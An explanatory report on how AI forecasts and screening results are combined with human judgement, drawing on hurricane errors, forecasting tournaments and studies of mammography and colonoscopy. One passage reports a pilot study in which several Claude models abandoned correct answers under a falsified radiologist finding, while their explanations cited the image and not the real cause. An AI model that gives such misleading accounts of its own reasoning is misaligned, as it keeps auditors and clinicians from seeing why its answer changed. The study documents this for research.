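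A British trial may become a much larger source of such cases. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which involves 700,000 women at 30 sites and is testing AI in place of the second reader.

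## Combining forecasting models with human judgement

Hurricane forecasters combine a machine's results with their own judgement every six hours and learn within five days how far off they were, whereas reviewers of mammograms may wait three years to learn that they dismissed a cancer. The US National Hurricane Center also publishes the errors of its official forecasts beside those of the models its staff consult. Its records are therefore some of the best evidence on what people add to an AI's forecast.

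### From the AI's run to the official forecast

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the AI model that has done best in these comparisons. The developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. Each run starts from the current state of the global atmosphere, on a grid with points 28 km apart. The model then predicts the weather step by step for up to 15 days, including each storm's track (the path of its centre), its strength and how far its winds extend.

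A traditional physics model starts from similar data but solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The AI relies on patterns it has learned from past weather and takes less than a minute to produce a 15-day forecast on a specialised chip, so it can easily be run many times. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same storm, each showing a slightly different possible outcome. DeepMind's ensemble had 50 members in 2025 and has 1,000 in 2026. If 300 of the 1,000 bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast chance of those winds there is 30%. Averaging the members gives a single track, but it can be misleading. If half the members turn a storm north and half send it west, the average track runs between the two groups, where few members show the storm going.

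As Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*, the Center's forecasters have until 3 p.m. for the noon forecast (in Universal Time), but the main American physics model does not finish its noon run until about 4 p.m. They therefore use the model's 6 a.m. run and shift the whole track so that its predicted noon position matches the storm's actual position.

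Forecasters then compare the physics models, the AI models and the consensus aids, which combine several models. The simplest aid is an average. A more elaborate one, called HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its known biases. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, AI and physics models make different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is. The forecaster decides how much to rely on each model and forecasts the storm's position and maximum wind at eight points between 12 hours and five days ahead.

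### The AI's errors and the official errors

The Center first used AI-based models of this kind in live forecasting in the 2025 season. The table gives average errors from the Center's own report, in nautical miles for track and knots for strength. In each cell, the official forecast's error comes first and that of DeepMind's ensemble average second.

| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic strength | Eastern Pacific strength |
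|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

The AI predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times. Its error was 18% smaller at three days in the Atlantic and 27% smaller at four days in the eastern Pacific. The two predicted storm strength about equally well in the Atlantic, but the official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 and 49 forecasts in the two basins, many for the same few storms, so the official forecast's small lead at five days in the Atlantic could easily be due to chance.

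The figures for 2026 are partial, compiled up to 6 September by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were more accurate than both.

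The National Hurricane Center's tables for 2025 show that its official track forecasts are no longer more skilful than those of every individual model. Hogsett's statement to the National Weather Service that the official forecast is the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast", was fair for the older models. Over 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about 5% more skilful than those of the best older model, the European physics model.

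Hogsett, Franklin and two of the Center report's authors also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model. This overlap matters less than it would in a study that depended on expert opinion, because track error is the distance between the forecast position and the position the Center settles on after the storm.

The forecasters could consult the AI's track, so these figures do not compare AI with unaided people. For Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, DeepMind's model predicted the track as well as the official forecasts or slightly better. Four days before landfall, the official forecast had a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to slides by NOAA, the Center's parent agency. Hogsett said the AI models had identified the likely track and strength very early, and that this had been very valuable to the forecasters.

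### What forecasters add when the AI has the better track

One reason not to simply copy the more accurate track is that computer models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and an evacuation is hard to organise around a landfall that keeps moving. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Suppose a new run moves the landfall 60 miles east. A forecaster who moves the official track 20 miles east and waits for the next run will be 40 miles off if the shift is real, but will have avoided a false alarm if the next run moves back.

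For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped erratically while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Consistency is a weak reason to need a person, though, because a program could also smooth the AI's predicted track by averaging its last few runs. The case for human judgement is somewhat better when predicting a storm's strength. Forecasters find rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day, especially hard to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts caught more of these episodes between 2023 and 2025 than the comparison models did, even after allowing for false alarms. DeepMind's model was available in only one of those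 seasons, so the result mostly shows that forecasters improved on older models.

Much of the remaining work is turning a forecast into advice. The Center issues a watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds or a storm surge are expected, and a warning about 36 hours before. An ensemble can estimate the chance of hurricane-force winds at every point on a coast, but someone has to decide what chance justifies a warning and explain the danger so that people act on it. Hogsett describes forecasting as communicating a range of possibilities and their risks, and thinks that lives would be at greater risk without experts to do it. Forecast errors in miles and knots don't measure how well the Center does this work, and a more accurate AI track doesn't make it unnecessary.

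### When an average beats both forecasts

Forecasters use consensus aids because averaging cancels out some of the errors. Let σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> be the typical errors of two forecasts (the square root of the average squared error), and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, the typical error of their average is

½ √(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + 2ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>).

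The second column of the table applies this to two forecasts that each have an error of 10. The third column shows how inaccurate the second forecast can be before averaging the two is less accurate than using the first alone.

| Correlation of errors | Error of the average | Largest useful error in the second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 10.5 |

When the errors of two forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the forecasts improves accuracy by almost nothing, and it reduces accuracy if the second forecast is more than 5% worse than the first. People and models that rely on the same evidence tend to make correlated errors, which is the same problem as double-counting shared evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger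 one that duplicates information already in the combined forecast.

The formula also gives a rough idea of whether the Center should average its own track with DeepMind's. At three days in the Atlantic, the Center's average error was 81.4 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 66.5. If these averages are treated as typical errors, an equal average of the two tracks would have been more accurate than DeepMind's alone only if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.61. A correlation that low seems unlikely because the forecasters had already used DeepMind's track in making theirs.

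A weaker forecast can still improve a combined forecast if it gets less weight. If two forecasts have errors of 10 and 15, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, an equal average has an error of 10.9, worse than the better forecast alone. Giving the weaker forecast one seventh of the weight reduces the error to 9.8. The gain is small, and finding the right weight requires a record of past errors.

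### Meehl's broken leg

A fixed weight can't allow for a fact that matters in only one case. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular evening. If the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes a company that predicts a property's value from similar sales and market trends, then reads that the foundations of a nearby building are shifting. A person can see at once that the news is bad for the price, but the statistical model has no input for it.

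A broken leg is decisive, while the tilting building shows which way to adjust the forecast but not how far. Most facts that tempt people to overrule a model are no stronger than the tilting building. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when the professor stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. If a headache is three times as common on the evenings he stays at home, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and he will still probably go out.

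People override formulas too often, partly because every case has some detail that the formula leaves out, and a vivid detail can seem decisive when it is only mildly informative. The formula may also account for that detail indirectly. For example, a sales forecast that includes last week's jump in orders may already reflect the promotion that a manager wants to adjust for.

Even a person who spots every real exception can make the results worse by adding false ones. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors are real exceptions, or "broken legs". Someone who corrects all 20 but also overrules the formula in 60 ordinary cases will change about 55 right answers to wrong ones and fix about 5 wrong ones, leaving about 870 correct. They would break even at about 24 false exceptions. This helps explain why the experts in Grove and Meehl's review so rarely beat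 the formulas, even though most had extra information.

Business planners routinely adjust computer forecasts of demand. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Larger changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

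The pattern fits Meehl's argument. A planner who makes a large change probably knows something specific, such as the loss of a major customer, while a small change may reflect only a feeling that the number looks wrong. An adjustment helps only if the result is closer to the new forecast than to the old one, so raising a forecast from 100 to 110 helps only if sales exceed 105. If the original forecast has a typical error of 20, an unfounded change of 10 increases the error to 22.4, and an unfounded change of 2 increases it to 20.1. Small unfounded changes therefore do little damage individually, but they waste planners' time.

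### People and AI in event forecasting

Participants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probabilities of events such as elections and company announcements. In summer 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

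For a question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(*p*<sub>bots</sub> / *p*<sub>pros</sub>),

where each *p* is the team's probability of a yes. If the professionals gave 70%, a 20-point deficit would mean that the bots gave about 57%. A deficit of 0.26 points would mean that they gave 69.8%.

When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous season. Adding more bots didn't help either, as a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

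The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges the problem and plans a new round of human predictions. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions at about the same time.

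Averaging the forecasts of two equally good teams is promising as long as their errors differ. Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, tested their AI system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone.

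A much weaker AI can also help. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four language models, without internet access, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast, mostly from a market or a crowd of human forecasters. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The best model's score was about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score, but adding the models with suitable weights improved the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

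To find the weight for a single model, let *g* be the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome. The best combination is *g* + λ(*f* − *g*), with

λ = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²].

The model should get some weight if adjusting the existing forecast towards it tends to improve accuracy, even if the model is usually less accurate than the existing forecast. Suppose past questions give the model a weight (λ) of 0.15. If the market forecast for the chance of an interest rate cut is 70% and the model's forecast is 55%, the combined forecast is about 68%.

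Tiwari and colleagues found that the models contributed most where few people had traded or forecast, perhaps because larger groups had already used the information the models had. A model's contribution fell by about half when it saw the existing forecast before making its own. This supports keeping the two judgements separate at first, as screening programmes do.

Equal weighting is riskier. In a tournament on the prospects of new business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human's predictions with those of the best AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave worse results than the AI alone. Under the averaging formula, this happens when one forecaster is much better than the other or their errors are highly correlated.

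Unlike these studies, which all merged forecasts by a fixed rule, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) let people decide how to use an AI's advice. Its 991 participants answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. Surprisingly, one of the advanced assistants helped despite instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. With one unusual question excluded, the gain was 29% with the overconfident assistant and 41% with the other advanced one. People may have benefited from the discussion or the background facts as much as from the numbers, but the experiment could not separate these effects. The gain over people with a weaker assistant also does not show that people improved on the AI's own forecast.

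Alur and colleagues tested an AI as the integrator. Their system makes several separate forecasts for each question. When they asked a language model to read these and judge the right answer, it gave too much weight to outlying opinions and did worse than a simple average. It did better when they told it to find points on which the forecasts disagreed and search for facts that would settle them. Human integrators might also help more by investigating why forecasts disagree than by choosing a number between them, though this experiment did not test people.

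### How fast feedback helps people learn whom to trust

The Center issued 538 forecasts in the two ocean basins in 2025. Forecasters could check the first predicted position in each after 12 hours and the last after five days. They learn where the storm went whatever they predicted, whereas screening reviewers soon learn the outcome only for the women they recall. Business planners also get quick feedback, but it can be incomplete. A shop that orders too little stock learns how much it sold, but not how much it could have sold.

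Quick feedback matters because it takes many outcomes to distinguish skill from luck. If the AI's predicted track is closer than the official one to the storm's actual path in 55 of 100 independent forecasts, chance could easily explain the result, but it is an unlikely explanation for the same success rate over 400. Hurricane forecasters can collect that many comparisons in a season or two, although forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm share much of their error and so provide less evidence than independent ones.

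Tiwari and colleagues built this caution into their combining rule. The rule leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have been resolved. For each market or other source, it then combines a weight learned from all questions with one learned from that source alone, and the two count equally once the source has 50 results. A person deciding how far to trust a new AI could similarly start with its general record, then give more weight to its record on the kind of case at hand.

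Slow feedback causes another problem when the AI keeps changing. DeepMind put an updated version of its weather model into operation in October 2025 and greatly enlarged the ensemble for 2026. Forecasters can test a new version within a season, but people running a screening programme may not learn how far they should have trusted a system until after they have replaced it.

Even so, fast feedback has not yet closed the gap in track accuracy. The AI was still ahead in 2026, after the Center had published a full season of results. Forecasters may be giving the AI too little weight, or they may be accepting larger errors to keep their tracks consistent from one forecast to the next. The Center could test this by smoothing DeepMind's past tracks until they changed as little between forecasts as its own tracks do. If the smoothed tracks were still more accurate than the Center's, consistency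 would not explain the gap, and forecasters would have good reason to follow the AI's track more closely.

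## How errors arise, spread and are found

Medicine rarely has feedback as quick as a hurricane forecaster's, and what brings an error to light depends largely on where it began.

| Where the error begins | How it spreads | What usually reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses disease in a case it clears alone | No human looks at the case | A later diagnosis, or an audit of cleared cases |
| The AI gives a person a wrong result | The person accepts it | A second reader, further tests or a later diagnosis |
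| A case never reaches the AI | It gets fewer checks than planned | A count of cases sent against results returned |
| Equipment or software changes | Many results shift at once | A change in the share of cases the AI flags |

### Misses that no human sees

*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examines a rule under which an ophthalmologist sees only the eye images the AI flags. Sensitivity fell for diabetic eye disease and age-related macular degeneration, but not for blocked retinal veins. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the missed diabetic cases with a few extra reviews, but for macular degeneration it recovered little and required many more reviews.

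Several of the missed macular cases looked unusual, with extensive scarring or damage from severe short-sightedness. Lowering the threshold catches only the missed cases that scored slightly below it, and an unusual case may score far below it. Human review of borderline cleared images, one of the study's suggested safeguards, has the same limit.

Human readers and AI also miss some of the same cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reviews 18 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening, in women with earlier breast surgery or metal markers from a biopsy. The AI gave eight of the examinations a low score and marked the cancer itself in only three. Eight of the cancers were found as a lump, nine on extra MRI scans for women at high risk, and one by chance on a chest CT. The median delay was 239 days. Most women in ordinary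 screening don't get extra MRI scans, so cancers like those nine would probably go undetected for longer.

In other cases, AI and human readers miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* selected 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers that the AI missed and 21 mm for those that the human readers missed. If a service removed the human reader, the additional cancers it missed might therefore be mainly small, although 26 cases are too few to be sure.

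### Wrong results that people accept

In the best-known experiment on this, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

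| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect is harder to judge because these figures compare good advice with bad advice, and correct suggestions may account for part of the gap by improving ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not how often they are misled in practice.

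In one experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed an AI system's wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved results overall but misled readers on hard cases. The problem may not be specific to AI, since in another experiment the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

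The AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In the test with 60 mammograms that Hall reported, ten NHS readers had a median sensitivity of 71% without AI and 39% with it for the cancers that the AI missed. The researchers also tracked the readers' gaze, which changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how an AI's negative result can lead radiologists to drop a correct suspicion. Swedish radiologists judged 758 mammograms, then judged them again with AI at least six weeks later. The second time, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed. When individual readers changed their minds, they almost always dropped a suspicion rather than adding one. Two radiologists who shared one reading position dropped 66 suspicions and added two, while the other reader dropped 102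 and added four. Of the 168 dropped suspicions, 57 involved women with cancer. But half of the women in this test had cancer. In ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, a much larger share of such changes would be correct.

Errors can also pass from people to AI. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered from the image alone, received a false finding, and answered again. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from an image-analysis tool, and in 10 of 13 when a sentence attributed the same claim to a radiologist.

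The models' explanations almost never mentioned the conflict, and most cited the image as the reason for the new answer. An auditor who read only the final explanation would see no sign that the model had changed its answer. This was a small pilot, and the two versions differed in format as well as in source, so the radiologist's authority may not have caused the change.

### What helps people catch the error

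Training alone doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six written cases with a language model available. In one group, the model's suggestions contained deliberate errors in half of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

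Telling readers where an opinion came from takes less effort, and some evidence supports it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 19.1% of readings when they knew the first reader was an AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not.

Second readers missed many of the first readers' errors. First readers, human and AI combined, missed a cancer in 52 readings and raised a false alarm in 394, counting each breast as a separate reading. Second readers found 20 of the missed cancers and dismissed 193 of the false alarms. They were best at recognising common harmless features. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

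Another safeguard is to have people examine a case before they see the AI's marks. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each examination first without the marks and then with them. MASAI did not test this reading order separately, so its good results can't show how much the order contributed.

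### Cases that never reach the AI

In the GEMINI evaluation in the Aberdeen area, de Vries and colleagues report that an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. As a result, images from 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never went to the AI. The system also excluded some examinations by design, so the AI read the mammograms of 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended, or 63%.

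The fault did not harm the usual service, because two people read every mammogram anyway. Human readers found cancer at almost the same rate in women affected by the fault as in the others (10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000). But the affected women lost the extra check, which found about one more cancer per 1,000 women. Allowing for examinations that the AI would have rejected, the fault probably delayed four or five diagnoses.

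The missing results could have done more harm in a service where AI replaces the second reader. If the software had treated a missing result as "no recall", nearly a third of the women would have had only one human reader and no AI reading. A service can prevent this by comparing the number of examinations sent with the number of results returned each day, and by sending every case without a result to a second human reader.

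Eight of the nine British screening services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed used paper to track readings, and staff saw it as a safeguard against sending a woman the wrong result. AI can't use a paper worksheet, so a service that goes digital to use AI needs another way to catch such mistakes.

### When the equipment or software changes

An AI's score depends on how the X-ray machine produces and processes the image. Upgrading the machine's software can change the scores even if the AI and the women being screened stay the same. The GEMINI team had found in 2023 that such an upgrade changed an AI's performance at the same site, so they paused changes to the machines for GEMINI.

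The team had planned to recalibrate the AI before the study began, as its vendor recommended, but had neither the time nor the approvals, so they used thresholds from older data. The AI then recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier study. For 10,889 women, that is about 170 more recall recommendations. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the increase was due to either chance or an upgrade to the X-ray software between the two studies, but they can't tell which from their data.

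Kelly and colleagues found a larger shift. Google's system recommended recall for 6.3% of women on mammograms from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on those from a newer Hologic model. The newer model produced only 4,692 of the roughly 82,500 images from the two machines, so their combined rate was about 6.6%. Anyone watching only the combined rate would have seen almost nothing unusual, so a service needs separate figures for each type of machine.

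This probably contributed to the high recall rates at the start of the London test. The first thresholds were also out of date because human readers had become more selective and the mix of women had changed. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can compensate for moderate shifts, but that a major change in imaging may require retraining the model.

De Vries and colleagues suggest testing with breast phantoms, objects that imitate breast tissue. A service could X-ray the same phantom before and after an upgrade and compare the AI's scores. Unlike most monitoring, this could reveal a shift before it affected anyone.

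### How triage changes what readers see

Triage makes cancer more common among the remaining examinations, and readers may change their standards in response. In the Swedish test of 758 mammograms, the radiologists did not know that half of the women had cancer. The table compares the decisions they made without AI to those other radiologists had made about the same women in ordinary screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
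|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test with half cancers, without AI | 81% | 67% |

The researchers think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. It may also have mattered that the radiologists had no earlier images or information about the women, and that a false alarm had no consequences for anyone. Triage changes the mix of cases much less than this test did, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

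Some change in standards is reasonable. Suppose recalling a woman is worthwhile once her odds of cancer reach 1 to 10. The more common cancer is in her group, the weaker the evidence her image needs to provide. Here are the figures for the earlier example, in which the AI separates the 6,000 lowest-scoring examinations from the other 4,000.

| Group | Cancers per 1,000 | The image must multiply the odds by |
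|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 women | 8 | 12 |
| The 4,000 higher scores | 19.5 | 5 |
| The 6,000 lowest scores | 0.33 | 300 |

Readers of the higher-scoring group should recall women on weaker evidence than before, so their old recall rates are no longer a fair standard. The last row matters for services that give low-scoring examinations to a single reader. A reader who knows that an examination is low-scoring has good reason to discount all but the clearest signs, and would see a cancer only about once in 3,000 examinations. The human check on this group may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

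### Losing skills

People who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

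*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country. A change in the patients could explain the fall, particularly if doctors used AI for only some kinds of patient. The doctors may also have become less careful without losing any skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

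| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start, though for the inexperienced doctors this was after adjusting for differences between patients. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. It is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish study's adjusted estimate, although the two studies counted different growths. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

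How people use the AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites an experiment in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better than other students during practice but worse once they lost access. A tutoring version of the same model, designed with teachers' guidance, largely avoided this later disadvantage.

In Heydari's model, the kind of knowledge people gain can matter as much as the amount. The model has 25 equally common types of case. The AI solves 20 of them and always fails on the other five, its blind spots. A person can at first solve ten of the types the AI solves and one of its blind spots, and keeps learning until they can solve 17 types, or 68% of cases.

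| How the person learned | AI's types solved | Blind spots solved | Best possible accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the AI's answers | 16 | 1 | 84% |
| Attempting each case first | 14.3 on average | 2.7 on average | 91% |

The two people score the same when they work alone, but the second is far more useful for catching the AI's errors. In the model, involving the second person in the next case is worth their time, but with the first person it is better to leave the case to the AI.

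The result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing about the blind spots while using the AI's answers. If they learned equally from both ways of working, the difference would disappear. The model also assumes that the pair always keeps a correct answer when either has one, though real teams sometimes lose it. Still, it shows why testing staff's unaided accuracy may not reveal whether they can act as a safeguard.

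*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that enough practice during AI-assisted work can prevent a group from getting stuck in a cycle of heavier AI use and declining skill. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) list ways to provide that practice. Employers can reserve some work to be done without AI, require a minimum number of unaided cases before giving access, or have people commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. These steps usually reduce output in the short term, because the AI is often better at the work than the person practising. In their model, people build the most skill with an AI that mostly works but sometimes fails, because they have no reason to stay ready for failures if the AI never fails.

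### Monitoring the AI and the people

A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing that a system is performing badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

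Schiaffino and colleagues consider monitoring mandatory in any screening programme that uses AI, and recommend tracking recalls, biopsies and cancers found. The share of women the AI flags is the quickest figure to collect. If an AI normally flags 6% of women and a service screens 500 a week, the weekly rate will vary by chance between about 4% and 8%. A jump to 10.9% would stand out within a week, but a rise to 7% could take more than a month to confirm. Only about four of those 500 women would have cancer, too few to show in a week whether the AI had started to miss more cancers.

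A steady flag rate can also hide a serious fault. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. When the researchers simulated selection by illness instead, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could see the problem only by comparing each group's scores with a separate measure of health.

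Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the AI's sensitivity with that of human readers requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group of women. Their two months of live testing found 73 in total.

To learn what the AI is missing, a service can have people read a random sample of the cases it cleared. If a share *p* of all cleared cases contain disease, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after an audit with no misses:

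*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*.

If 3,000 audited cases contain no misses, the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 3,000 takes about 9,000 cases without a miss.

In the example, the AI cleared 6,000 examinations and missed two cancers, or 1 in 3,000. An audit of 3,000 cleared examinations that found no cancers would still not rule out about six missed cancers in every 6,000 cleared. The audit would take 50 hours at a minute per examination and use up a quarter of the readings that triage had saved.

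An audit of 9,000 would also be unlikely to find no cancers. At a true rate of 1 in 3,000, a sample of that size contains three on average, and finding three raises the upper limit to about 1 in 1,200. The true rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000 for the service to have an even chance of finding none.

These limits assume that the auditors spot every cancer in the sample. If they spot only half, a clean audit of 3,000 cases puts the limit at 2 per 1,000. Auditors may do worse if they know that the AI has cleared the cases, so it is better to mix these cases into ordinary reading lists without a label.

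Because people and AI miss some of the same cancers, the service also has to link its records to later diagnoses. For each examination, it should store the AI's score, the software version, the threshold and the machine that took the images. When a cancer appears two years later, staff can check whether the AI missed it, a reader overruled a correct flag, or the images never reached the AI.

People need testing too. Heydari suggests inserting deliberate errors to see whether staff catch them, and occasionally measuring how well they work without AI. The size of the AI's benefit is a poor substitute for either test because it can grow while people do worse both with and without AI. If accuracy with AI falls from 90% to 85% and accuracy without it falls from 80% to 70%, the benefit rises from 10 points to 15.

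A service should decide in advance which results will make it stop. In London, Kelly and colleagues set a target for the AI's recall rate and also required the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual level. A rule for audits is harder to set. Suppose a service accepts a miss rate of 1 in 3,000 and will stop clearing cases by AI if an audit of 3,000 cases finds four or more misses. A system with that miss rate would trigger the rule by chance only 2% of the time. But if the miss rate tripled to 1 in 1,000, a single audit would trigger it only 35% of the time. Stopping at three misses would raise that to 58%, but a system with the accepted miss rate would then trigger the rule in 8% of audits.

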